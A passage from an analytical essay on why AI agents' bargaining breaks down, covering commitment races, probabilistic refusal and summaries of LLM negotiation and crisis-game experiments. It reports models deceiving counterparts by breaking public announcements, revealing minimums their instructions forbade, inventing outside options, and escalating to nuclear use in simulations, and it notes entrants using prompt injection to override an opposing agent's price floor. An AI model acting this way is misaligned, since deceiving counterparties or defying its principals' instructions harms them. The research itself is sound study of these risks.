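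Another way is for an agent to commit without seeing the other side's commitment, but to a program that backs down if their demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case where this would help. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same, and then neither successor can back down.

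Each AI could have told its successor to retreat if the two demands turned out to be incompatible, but an opponent that expected this would have more reason to demand 60. Suppose each side chooses between two programs. A firm program demands 60 whatever happens. A yielding program also demands 60, but it takes 40 against a firm program and splits equally with another yielding program. The table shows what one side gets.

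| | Other program is firm | Other program is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Own program is firm | 0 | 60 |
| Own program is yielding | 40 | 50 |

An agent does better with a firm program if the other side is more than 80 per cent likely to yield. If two agents each put that likelihood at 90 per cent, both will choose firm programs and get nothing.

Smarter opponents can make yielding even less attractive. A program could take 90 from any opponent that yields and settle for 40 against any that doesn't. A yielding program would get 10 from it and a firm one 60. An agent that expects to meet such programs therefore has good reason to be firm, though two firm programs still clash. (Renegotiation programs are designed to avoid this trap by offering nothing extra to an opponent that raises its demand in response to them.)

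The agents might still avoid breakdown if they reason alike. If two exact copies face the same choice, each can infer that the other will decide as it does. Each can then see that demanding 60 would leave both with nothing, so both ask for 50. Some decision theories treat this correlation as a reason to act even when neither agent can affect the other.

DiGiovanni objects that agents can share a decision theory and still decide differently. They may describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Two agents seem most likely to decide alike when both run on the same language model, but even then their principals will have given them different instructions and information.

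DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, and the argument supports this well. The claim doesn't imply that clashes are inevitable or even rational. How often agents would clash depends on what they expect of each other, which the model doesn't specify.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. If one of them learns that the other has already committed, it adapts to that commitment. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and early enough for the other to find out and adapt.

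This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the AIs meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

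The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose two AIs must share 100 hours of computing time, and one can use at most 50 of them while the other can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 hours for one and 67 for the other. If each insists on the definition that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 hours, although each thinks it is asking only for what is fair.

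Kokotajlo argues that an AI capable of doing much damage won't necessarily foresee and avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early also makes agents commit before they are wise. AIs might also bind themselves more thoroughly than people can, by altering their own code, and might worry less about their reputations. Kokotajlo is tentative about these claims and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. DiGiovanni similarly argues that an AI could be good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating towards a shared goal, and still handle commitment races badly.

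But DiGiovanni avoids relying on the idea of a race, which suggests a haste that the argument about programs doesn't require. Kokotajlo's AIs go wrong largely because they hurry, whereas DiGiovanni's agents could have plenty of time, consider every contingency and still prefer not to see each other's demands.

DiGiovanni also thinks that talk of "moving first" can mislead, because it might suggest that an agent should ignore everything its opponent has committed to, including an offer to make any conflict less destructive for both. Learning about an opponent's demand could leave an agent worse off, but that is no reason to think that learning about such an offer would.

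### Refusing some of the time

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) argues that capable agents will rarely threaten each other or race to commit, because a simple policy from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky removes the gain from doing either.

Suppose one side proposes a division of 100 and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. The responder thinks 50 is fair, but the proposer offers 40 and keeps 60. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, the same as from a fair offer. So the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, which leaves the proposer with slightly less on average than a fair offer would. The table applies the same rule to other offers.

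| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | Just under 83% | Just under 50 | 33 |
| 10 | 90 | Just under 56% | Just under 50 | 6 |

A responder who refused every offer below 50 would also make unfair offers unprofitable, but would get nothing when a proposer made one anyway. People behave a little like Samin's responder. According to the reference page *Ultimatum Game*, people in experiments almost always accept half, and the smaller an offer is below that, the more often they refuse it.

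The policy gives in more often when a clash is more destructive. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets 2 from the fair outcome, a driver who makes the other swerve gets 5, and each loses 100 in a crash. The policy can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still deter aggression, because an aggressive driver then averages only 1.85, less than the 2 from the fair outcome.

Under this policy, the chance of acceptance depends on the offer, not on when the proposer committed to it. A proposer who locked in a demand for 60 a year ago faces the same odds as one who thought of it today, so there is no reason to rush to commit first. The policy also makes disagreements about fairness less likely to end in breakdown. In the computing-time example, an AI that considers 50 hours each fair would accept 33 hours about three times in four, so the two would fail to agree about a quarter of the time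 instead of always.

But the responder can't calculate the right odds unless it knows what the proposer stands to gain. Samin advises a responder that knows nothing about this to refuse, which would make ordinary private information a frequent cause of breakdown.

The refusal must also be final, as readers pointed out in the discussion of Samin's essay. If the proposer can make another offer, it could start by offering 10, which the responder would accept about five times in nine, leaving the proposer with 90. If the responder refused, the proposer could offer 50, which the responder would accept, so the proposer would average about 72. The responder can prevent this by refusing all later unfair offers and sometimes fair ones too, but it will then lose deals when a proposer returns with a better offer for an honest reason, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

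So the policy is itself a commitment, because even when the random draw requires the responder to refuse 40, it would still rather have 40 than nothing. The proposer must believe that the responder will refuse anyway, and must be able to check the odds, since a responder could refuse without making a draw and claim that it had made one.

### What if the proposer expected something else?

The policy deters only proposers who expect to meet it. DiGiovanni distinguishes what is best given an agent's information at the time from what is best in hindsight. A proposer might commit to demanding 60 because it expects most responders to give in, then meet one that refuses a sixth of the time. The demand was still a sensible gamble given what the proposer knew.

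The responder can't easily call this a mistake, since it also chose its policy before seeing what this proposer would do. A reader of Samin's essay makes the same point about threats. The side making a threat and the side receiving it would each like the other to adjust, so the argument for standing firm applies equally to both.

Samin's answer compares the problem to a boulder rolling towards a car. A driver should swerve if the boulder fell by accident, but if somebody sent it because they expected drivers to swerve, always swerving would invite more boulders. Likewise, a responder should concede no more to an agent that made itself immovable to win concessions than to an ordinary opponent making the same demand. If everyone knew that responders followed this rule, nobody would gain by becoming immovable. But this answer assumes the very expectations that the objection puts in doubt, and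 it also requires responders to tell deliberate stubbornness from natural stubbornness.

The size of the penalty matters too. If responders accept a demand for 60 just under 5/6 of the time, a proposer who makes it does almost as well as a fair one, so demanding 60 becomes the better gamble if even a few responders always give in. A responder can deter more proposers by refusing more often, but then more deals fail when deterrence doesn't work. The table shows the outcomes when a proposer might meet either a responder with the given policy or a pushover who accepts anything.

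| Chance of accepting an offer of 40 | Proposer's average against this policy | Share of pushovers that makes demanding 60 worthwhile | Deals lost if the proposer demands 60 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 83% | Just under 50 | Almost any | 17% |
| 50% | 30 | More than 67% | 50% |
| 0% | 0 | More than 83% | 100% |

Probabilistic refusal is therefore a good way to limit the damage from an unfair demand, but a weak deterrent among agents of mixed ability. Agents that give in easily may be fairly common at first. In Affonso's experiments with the Nash demand game, language models tended to ask for less than half.

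### Would the agents reach an equilibrium?

Much of this dispute depends on whether agents will have accurate expectations about each other. If both sides choose between firm and yielding programs in the same way, and their expectations are correct, each is firm 20 per cent of the time, so they clash in 4 per cent of negotiations. Being firm is the better choice only when the other side is more than 80 per cent likely to yield. Two agents that are each 90 per cent sure the other will yield are therefore both firm and clash every time, while two that are each 70 per cent sure both yield and never clash.

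Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni considers this a very strong assumption for agents that can choose among a huge range of conditional commitments. These agents will be unsure which commitment their opponent has picked, and they have a reason not to find out before choosing their own.

Agents might use each other's past behaviour to learn what to expect. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a result in 1993 about rational learning leading to equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may not be a good guide to the current negotiation, because an opponent's earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes and its expectations about others will have changed since.

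Agents might instead predict each other by asking what they would do in the other's place. This works only if there is a single rational choice. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that there will be several groups of rational agents, whose members can predict each other but not outsiders. The economist David Pearce made a similar point in 1984, writing that "expectations may be mismatched" if a player could reasonably use several strategies. DiGiovanni adds that people often depart from equilibrium even in much simpler games.

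DiGiovanni would rather treat each agent as a decision-maker facing an uncertain world, and ask what it could plausibly believe about its opponent. This is more realistic, but a theory that allows almost any belief also allows almost any rate of breakdown. DiGiovanni admits that narrowing the range will be hard, but says that relying on equilibrium because it is easier to analyse is like searching only under the streetlight.

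The case against expecting equilibrium is most convincing for rare, high-stakes encounters between unfamiliar agents, and less so for ordinary commerce, where an agent may negotiate thousands of similar deals and its developer can see how often they fail. Students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment learned to avoid clashes within 16 rounds. Software should be able to learn at least as fast if successive negotiations are similar.

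### Language models that write and read strategies

Early attempts to have real programs read each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading an opponent's code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether models can predict what a program will do. The researchers used 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Most models did worse on programs that acted partly at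 random. This is a drawback for probabilistic refusal, because opponents have to recognise it.

The Kimi K2 model then wrote programs for the same game and for the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense. Each pair of agents played ten times, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

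The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the others. In a simulation where more successful types spread, the population could settle into being all cooperative or all deceptive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first game. After that, they relied much more on their opponents' past behavior, although the agents kept adapting to each other between games. This suggests that reading code matters most when two agents first meet, which is also when a mistaken expectation could do the most damage.

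Glass replaced code with short strategies in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either shares 60 equally or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided what each of nine strategies would do as dictator against each of the nine, including itself. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings, and one agreed with it on 79 and the other on 78. A strategy that shares only with those that would share with it came first. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

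When two copies of the winning strategy meet, its rule allows two consistent outcomes. Each can share because the other would, or each can take because the other would. The judging model selected sharing. Glass attributes the choice to the judge, not the strategy, so the same two documents might produce a conflict under a different judge.

The game gives another reason to doubt predictions based on Nash equilibrium. If everyone else always takes, no strategy earns more than always taking, so universal taking is an equilibrium. But one of the other strategies in the tournament does at least as well as always taking against every opponent, and better against some. Glass shows that an author who thought any of the nine strategies might turn up would never choose always taking. This gives some support to DiGiovanni's view that predictions should start from what agents believe, although Glass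 still looks for an equilibrium in which those beliefs match the strategies people choose.

Neither study let agents argue over price. In Glass's game, sharing always means an equal split, so two agents that want to cooperate can't disagree about how much each should get, but they can disagree about whom to punish. One strategy takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, including players that share with everybody. Another takes from anyone who would exploit a player that shares with everybody. Both are meant to protect cooperation, and they came second and third in the tournament, but each took everything from the other when they met.

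## How language-model agents bargain and threaten

In other experiments, from 2025 and 2026, language models negotiated over prices, contracts and shared resources. They nearly always reached a deal when they could keep revising their offers, but failed far more often when both sides had to make a final choice at the same time. The second setup is closer to the position of two agents that have each locked in a demand. Most of the models tested already have stronger successors.

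### Contracts with a hidden fact

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested bargaining with private information. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they can attach messages. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

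Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides of 240 negotiations. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal, and the agents captured 95 per cent of the available surplus before losses from delay. But they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's equilibrium. Each round of delay shrank a side's payoff by between 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the version, and the prompts included this information. After these losses, the agents kept 66 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium.

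A round of offers between programs takes seconds, so a real company would probably lose much less than that figure, which Liang and Xu describe as a stress test. The pattern of delay is more informative. In theories of private information, a buyer with low demand holds out to prove that it can't pay more. In the equilibrium, talks last about half a round longer with low-demand buyers than with high-demand ones. The models' talks lasted 3.08 rounds when demand was low and 2.88 when it was high, a difference of only 0.2 rounds, so nearly all of the delay occurred regardless of the buyer's demand.

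Liang and Xu think the agents were searching for good terms by trial and error. The paper's variations on the seller's information changed only how likely the seller thought high demand was. Letting the seller see demand too would better test what private information contributes.

More capable models found better terms but didn't settle faster. Each company's strongest model always reached a deal, and together these three captured 98.9 per cent of the surplus, before accounting for delay. The oldest models reached a deal 96.8 per cent of the time and captured 91 per cent. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, they accepted a contract that lost money for one side. The strongest models never did this. A high agreement rate can therefore include deals that one side should have refused.

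The division of the surplus depended mostly on how patient the prompts made each side, which explained 90 per cent of the variation produced by the experiment's design. This gives a principal the new tactic of telling its agent to act very patient even when the principal is in a hurry. In the experiment, each agent's prompt stated how patient the other was, so neither had reason to doubt the other's patience. Outside the experiment, an opponent would have to take a claim of patience on trust, and nearly every principal would have reason to make one. Talks lasted longest, at 3.4 rounds, when both agents were very patient, though 98 per cent of those talks still ended in a deal.

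When two models fail to agree, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one side with a program. The researchers know the program's limit price, urgency and attitude, but the model under test does not. In this benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 models each played the same 1,800 price negotiations. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal.

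Twelve of the models reached a deal more than 93 per cent of the time when one was possible, and almost never when it wasn't. The exception was the much older GPT-4o-mini, which missed nearly half of the possible deals. The models differed more in the prices they got. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, at 99.9 per cent, but kept only 52 per cent of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 69 per cent. Most models did worst against a version of the program that used hardball pressure.

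Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of revealing private information about an opponent. They first gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds of each hidden type of opponent, which closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and the best possible play. Telling it the opponent's actual type closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. Opus 4.7 was already making 98 per cent of the possible deals, so knowing the opponent's type mostly helped it get a better price. A side that reveals its limit to an agent like this should expect worse terms, which is a reason not to disclose it even when disclosure would prevent some breakdowns.

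The program follows fixed formulas and never binds itself to a price, so TERMS-Bench can test how a model handles private information and pressure, but not how it would respond to a demand that really was final.

### Firm and friendly agents

The largest experiment was an international competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained 180,098 times over a rental contract, a job offer, or the price of a chair or table. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth, which includes sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, which includes pressing one's own needs.

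Warm agents reached deals significantly more often than cold ones, and did better overall for that reason. When talks ended in agreement, though, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents took more of the value. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that dominant agents reached deals less often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they took more of the value.

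A union that makes a high final demand accepts the same trade-off. An agent instructed to be firm also resembles Schelling's agent with fixed instructions, except that here the other side couldn't see the instructions. The instructions could still cause an impasse, but they gave the opponent no reason to concede beyond whatever firmness the agent conveyed in its messages.

These results are correlations, and people who asked for a warm agent may also have written better instructions in other ways. The organisers judged agents partly on speed and on the impression they left on opponents, so entrants had more reason to write friendly agents than a company that cares only about price would have. Comparing only completed deals may also be unfair to warm agents. If they reach agreement with tough opponents where cold agents would have failed, those extra deals will tend to be poor ones.

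Some entrants used tactics that have no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which an agent sends text meant to override the other agent's instructions. This could make an agent abandon a minimum price that is set only in its prompt, so such a minimum is a weaker commitment than it looks.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over the same house sale in an earlier study. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept anything above $225,000. The median price among people was $230,000, which split the surplus equally. When the models played both sides, the median for two of them was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The medians for the other two were about $226,000 and $228,500. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their minimum, although their instructions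 forbade it.

The model buyers were less rigid than people in how they made concessions. Shah and colleagues measure this rigidity on a scale from 0, for steady concessions throughout, to 1, for concessions squeezed into a short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64 and model buyers between 0.01 and 0.39. The price the models aimed for hardly changed, even in versions of the sale where one side had a better alternative and less time pressure, which should have improved its terms. With market details in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had this advantage.

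The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment responded strongly to differences in patience, perhaps because the prompts gave exact numbers and most of the models were more capable. An agent that ignores its own position could hold out when that position is too weak, causing a breakdown through misjudgement. Some models also bluffed. One, o4-mini, invented an outside alternative about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people.

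A model's general willingness to cooperate is a poor predictor of how hard it will bargain. In Affonso's experiments, the share of cooperative choices in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Demands in the Nash demand game varied much less, and cooperative models did not ask for less than the others. Cooperation also changed quickly between generations, falling from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rising from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tests one version of a model can't assume that the next will negotiate the same way.

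### Choosing at the same moment

Two agents may reach an agreement in conversation and then not act on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of agents a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone, and private projects that needed different mixtures of them. Each agent could send up to five messages before placing an order without seeing the other's. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. This is basically the Nash demand game with several goods and a conversation beforehand.

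Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 2,880 rounds in groups of four. Each model could work out the best joint plan by itself when it had all the facts. In pairs, they ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. The rate was 6.9 per cent when the two sides' best plans were compatible and 24.7 per cent when they conflicted most. When models played copies of themselves with strongly conflicting projects, exchanging messages cut the rate from 78.2 per cent to 30.5 per cent.

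Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash play again without private information, so each agent could see the other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents ordered too much fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent, but the share in which they abandoned an agreement barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. A language model identified the abandoned agreements, and its judgments matched those of humans only moderately well. Private information was therefore a fairly small part of the problem.

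In some of the failures, an agent proposed a split and then mistakenly worked out its order as though it had never made the proposal. In others, an agent got its partner to agree and then ordered whatever would maximize its own payoff. Only the second kind is an enforcement problem, because the agent broke its word to gain something. A system that turned the agreed quantities into binding orders would have prevented both kinds.

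Copies of the same model clashed more than different models did. When the projects conflicted most, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together ordered too much in 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 30.0 per cent for two copies of Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The other mixed pairs also failed less often than either of their models did with a copy of itself. This is some evidence against the hope that agents will avoid breakdown because they reason alike, since such agents may try to take the same scarce resource.

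In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness without any conversation. They tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, such as military escalation, each built around a simple two-player game. In one of these games, the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Models playing against themselves made matching choices in only 47 per cent of these stories on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choices. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 68 per cent.

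The table sets these results beside Liang and Xu's contract talks.

| Experiment | Chances to revise a demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu, contract talks | Up to ten rounds of offers | 1% |
| Yao and colleagues, strongly conflicting projects, copies of one model | Messages, then one final choice | 30.5% |
| The same, without messages | One final choice | 78.2% |
| Cobben and colleagues, Battle of the Sexes | One final choice | 53% |

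Because the tasks and models differ, only Yao and colleagues' two versions can be compared directly. Still, the pattern fits the theory of incompatible demands. The models rarely found compatible terms at the first attempt and did much better when they could adjust. Near-universal agreement in ordinary talks is therefore weak evidence about agents that commit to a demand first, because those agents can no longer adjust.

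It is harder to judge how often agents would stand firm. GT-HarmBench also includes 379 stories built around Chicken. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 77 per cent of these stories, so collisions made up at most 23 per cent of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in 92 per cent and the small Qwen3 8B in 36 per cent. Affonso's results also suggest that models tend to be cautious. On an index of risk-taking that combines two versions of Chicken with two other games, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for nine of the most capable models.

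A language model wrote the stories in GT-HarmBench. Each player made only one choice, so the benchmark can't test reputation or learning. Cobben and colleagues tried five rule changes meant to steer both sides towards the best overall outcome, including ways for players to communicate or commit themselves. Mediation worked best, and the improvements reached 31 per cent. A commitment that steers both sides towards the best overall outcome should have nearly the opposite effect on breakdown from one that locks a side into a demand.

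### Announcements that bind nobody

An agent could also try to influence the other side just by announcing what it will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to such announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action, which didn't have to match what it had announced.

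GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were all reliable in some games and unreliable in others. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in this game, but only 15.3 per cent in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in the effort game, but 61.9 per cent in a game where one player had to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group.

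In the settings where models most often broke their announcements, their private plans had described the deception in advance in more than nine cases out of ten. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructed each agent to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and to maximise its own outcome. The plans are also only text that the models produced when asked, so they may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

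Mixing different models also led to very unequal payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A single Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents earned only 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. In all ten rounds, the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, the Llama agent ordered it, and the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it heard the others' announcements before making its own.

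Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other in this way, because neither relied on the other's announcements. Both ordered the expensive meal throughout and earned 2 a round. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing that they would order it.

This kind of mismatch could make a real commitment dangerous. Suppose an agent has locked in a demand for 60 out of 100 and announces it. An opponent that would accept 40 if it believed the announcement will keep asking for 50 if it treats the announcement as talk, and there will be no deal. Announcing a commitment may therefore not be enough to make it work. We can't tell from Shi and colleagues' games how often this would happen, because none of the announcements in them was binding.

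Some models keep cooperating when nobody can punish them for stopping. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. But Opus 4.6 took advantage of the Llama agent in the diner's dilemma, so its cooperation in one game is not much reason to enforce promises from agents like it less in another.

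### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then chose a real one, without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

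The models often reasoned in Schelling's terms. By Payne's count, Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. But they had no way to bind themselves, and their actions matched their announcements only about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched half the time. Claude kept to 84 per cent of its announcements at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it exceeded its announcements in 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents could see the record but didn't adapt.

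Threats seldom made the other side back down. After one side took a nuclear step (anything from an alert to an attack), the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The few threats that worked mostly came from leaders who had already carried out a threat. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing badly.

At least 18 of the 21 games ended in a knockout, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 picked a slightly less extreme option, and a rule that imitated accidents changed it to all-out war.

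GPT-5.2 did much better in games with a deadline, winning six of eight. It lost all four games without one, in which it was mostly restrained. A leader who was about to lose had little to gain from restraint, so the approaching deadline encouraged escalation, whereas deadlines in wage talks often help the parties settle. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, however, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

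Some of the scenarios resemble the enforcement problem in which a side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found the models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. But the rising power read in its scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may only have been repeating their instructions. Gemini cited unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. The prompts described one leader as unpredictable, which probably helps explain Gemini's figure.

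Payne's games tested nerve more than bargaining. They rewarded victory and offered no binding treaty, so a leader who conceded moved towards defeat rather than towards a settlement that left both sides better off. The model also lost nothing in a nuclear war. The refusal to concede is still worrying, because real leaders sometimes make concessions when they are losing, but we can't use it to estimate how often such models would fail to reach a deal that suited both sides.

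The games between copies of the same model also suggest that believing the other side isn't enough to keep the peace. Two Claude leaders rated each other as highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and their game was over by the seventh. Two GPT-5.2 leaders also found each other credible, and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so this is only an illustration. It mattered what each leader was credible about, since the Claude leaders had shown that they would escalate and the GPT-5.2 leaders had shown that they would not.

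### Testing a binding demand

None of these experiments let an agent lock in a demand that the other side could check before replying, so the commitment tactic itself remains largely untested. Several came close to one part of it. The competition agents had fixed instructions that nobody else could see, Shi and colleagues' agents made public announcements that didn't bind them, and Yao and colleagues' agents made final choices that the other side couldn't see in time to respond.

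Researchers could test the tactic directly with the earlier example, in which two agents divide 100 and each may first try to lock in a demand. In theory, about four games in five would break down if nine attempts in ten succeeded. But agents would hardly ever clash if they asked for as little as Affonso's agents did when they couldn't commit.

The researchers could then let each agent see whether the other's attempt had succeeded before making its own. In theory this prevents every clash, but agents that treat announcements as mere talk might ignore what they see. The agents should also play many times with changing partners, because people in the laboratory learned with practice to avoid clashes. The prompt would matter too if it told the agents only to maximise their own payoff, since a company might reasonably give its agent that instruction without considering what happens when the other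 side's agent has the same one.

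## Making breakdown less costly

Some proposals are designed for cases where demands clash, and aim to reduce the resulting losses. Unions and employers have used simple versions for decades, and researchers have designed others for agents that can read or bind each other.

### Strikes without a stoppage

In a virtual strike, the workers keep working, but both sides give up what they would have lost in a real strike. The firm and workers in the earlier example together produce 10 a week, but would get only 5 and 4 during a strike. In a virtual strike, they still produce 10, the firm keeps 5, the workers keep 4, and the remaining 1 goes to charity. Each side is under as much pressure to settle as in a real strike, but the customers still get their goods. In 1999, staff at the Italian airline Meridiana worked without pay during a virtual strike, while the company gave up its flight revenue.

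Virtual strikes are very rare. Like a virtual strike, a holdout costs less than a real strike, but any union can start a holdout alone, while a virtual strike requires both sides to agree on the rules. Those rules must set how much each side may keep, and each side gains by claiming that a real strike would hardly hurt it.

A virtual strike may also be worse than a real one at revealing private information. A real strike costs a profitable firm more than an unprofitable one, so the union learns something about the firm's profitability from how long it holds out. A virtual strike with a fixed weekly payment to charity costs every firm the same. To be as informative, the payment would have to rise with the firm's true gain from a deal, which the union can't see.

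### Letting an arbitrator decide

Under binding arbitration, an outsider sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. In a labor dispute, this avoids a strike, but it may discourage serious bargaining beforehand. Suppose the union demands 80 of 100, the firm offers 40, and the arbitrator splits the difference at 60. If the union had first come down to 60, the award would have been 50. Any concession before the hearing worsens the award for the side that makes it, so both sides have a reason not to concede anything.

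Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salaries, is meant to discourage extreme demands. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged. An arbitrator who thinks 50 is fair would choose a firm's offer of 40 over a union's demand of 80, because 40 is closer to 50.

Laboratory evidence gives more support to the worry that arbitration encourages disputes than to final-offer arbitration as a remedy. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) had pairs bargain under several rules. Disputes were much rarer when pairs who failed to agree lost the whole sum than when an arbitrator would divide it. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration. Field evidence is harder to interpret because American states that require arbitration for police and firefighters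 usually also forbid them to strike.

Making breakdown less costly can reduce the average loss even if breakdown becomes more common. Suppose one negotiation in ten ends in a strike that costs 10, so the average loss is 1 per negotiation. If arbitration at a cost of 1 replaces strikes, and four negotiations in ten end that way, the average loss falls to 0.4.

Arbitration also changes who gets what. A union that expects 60 from a strike has no reason to accept an arbitrator who will probably award it 50. A proposal will suit both sides only if it reduces the damage from breakdown without weakening either side's position.

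### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) considered people who send delegates to bargain for them. They asked whether these people could change the delegates' instructions so that nobody would be worse off, however the delegates would otherwise have bargained. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The people don't have to predict how the talks would have gone or agree on what would be fair.

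Fearon's lottery would make breakdown less costly by replacing the conflict with a draw at the same odds, provided the loser respects the result. If a territory is worth 100, fighting would cost each state 15, and one state would win 60 per cent of the time, war is worth 45 to that state and 25 to the other. The lottery is worth 60 and 40, so each state gains 15 and the stronger one keeps its advantage.

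### Surrogate goals

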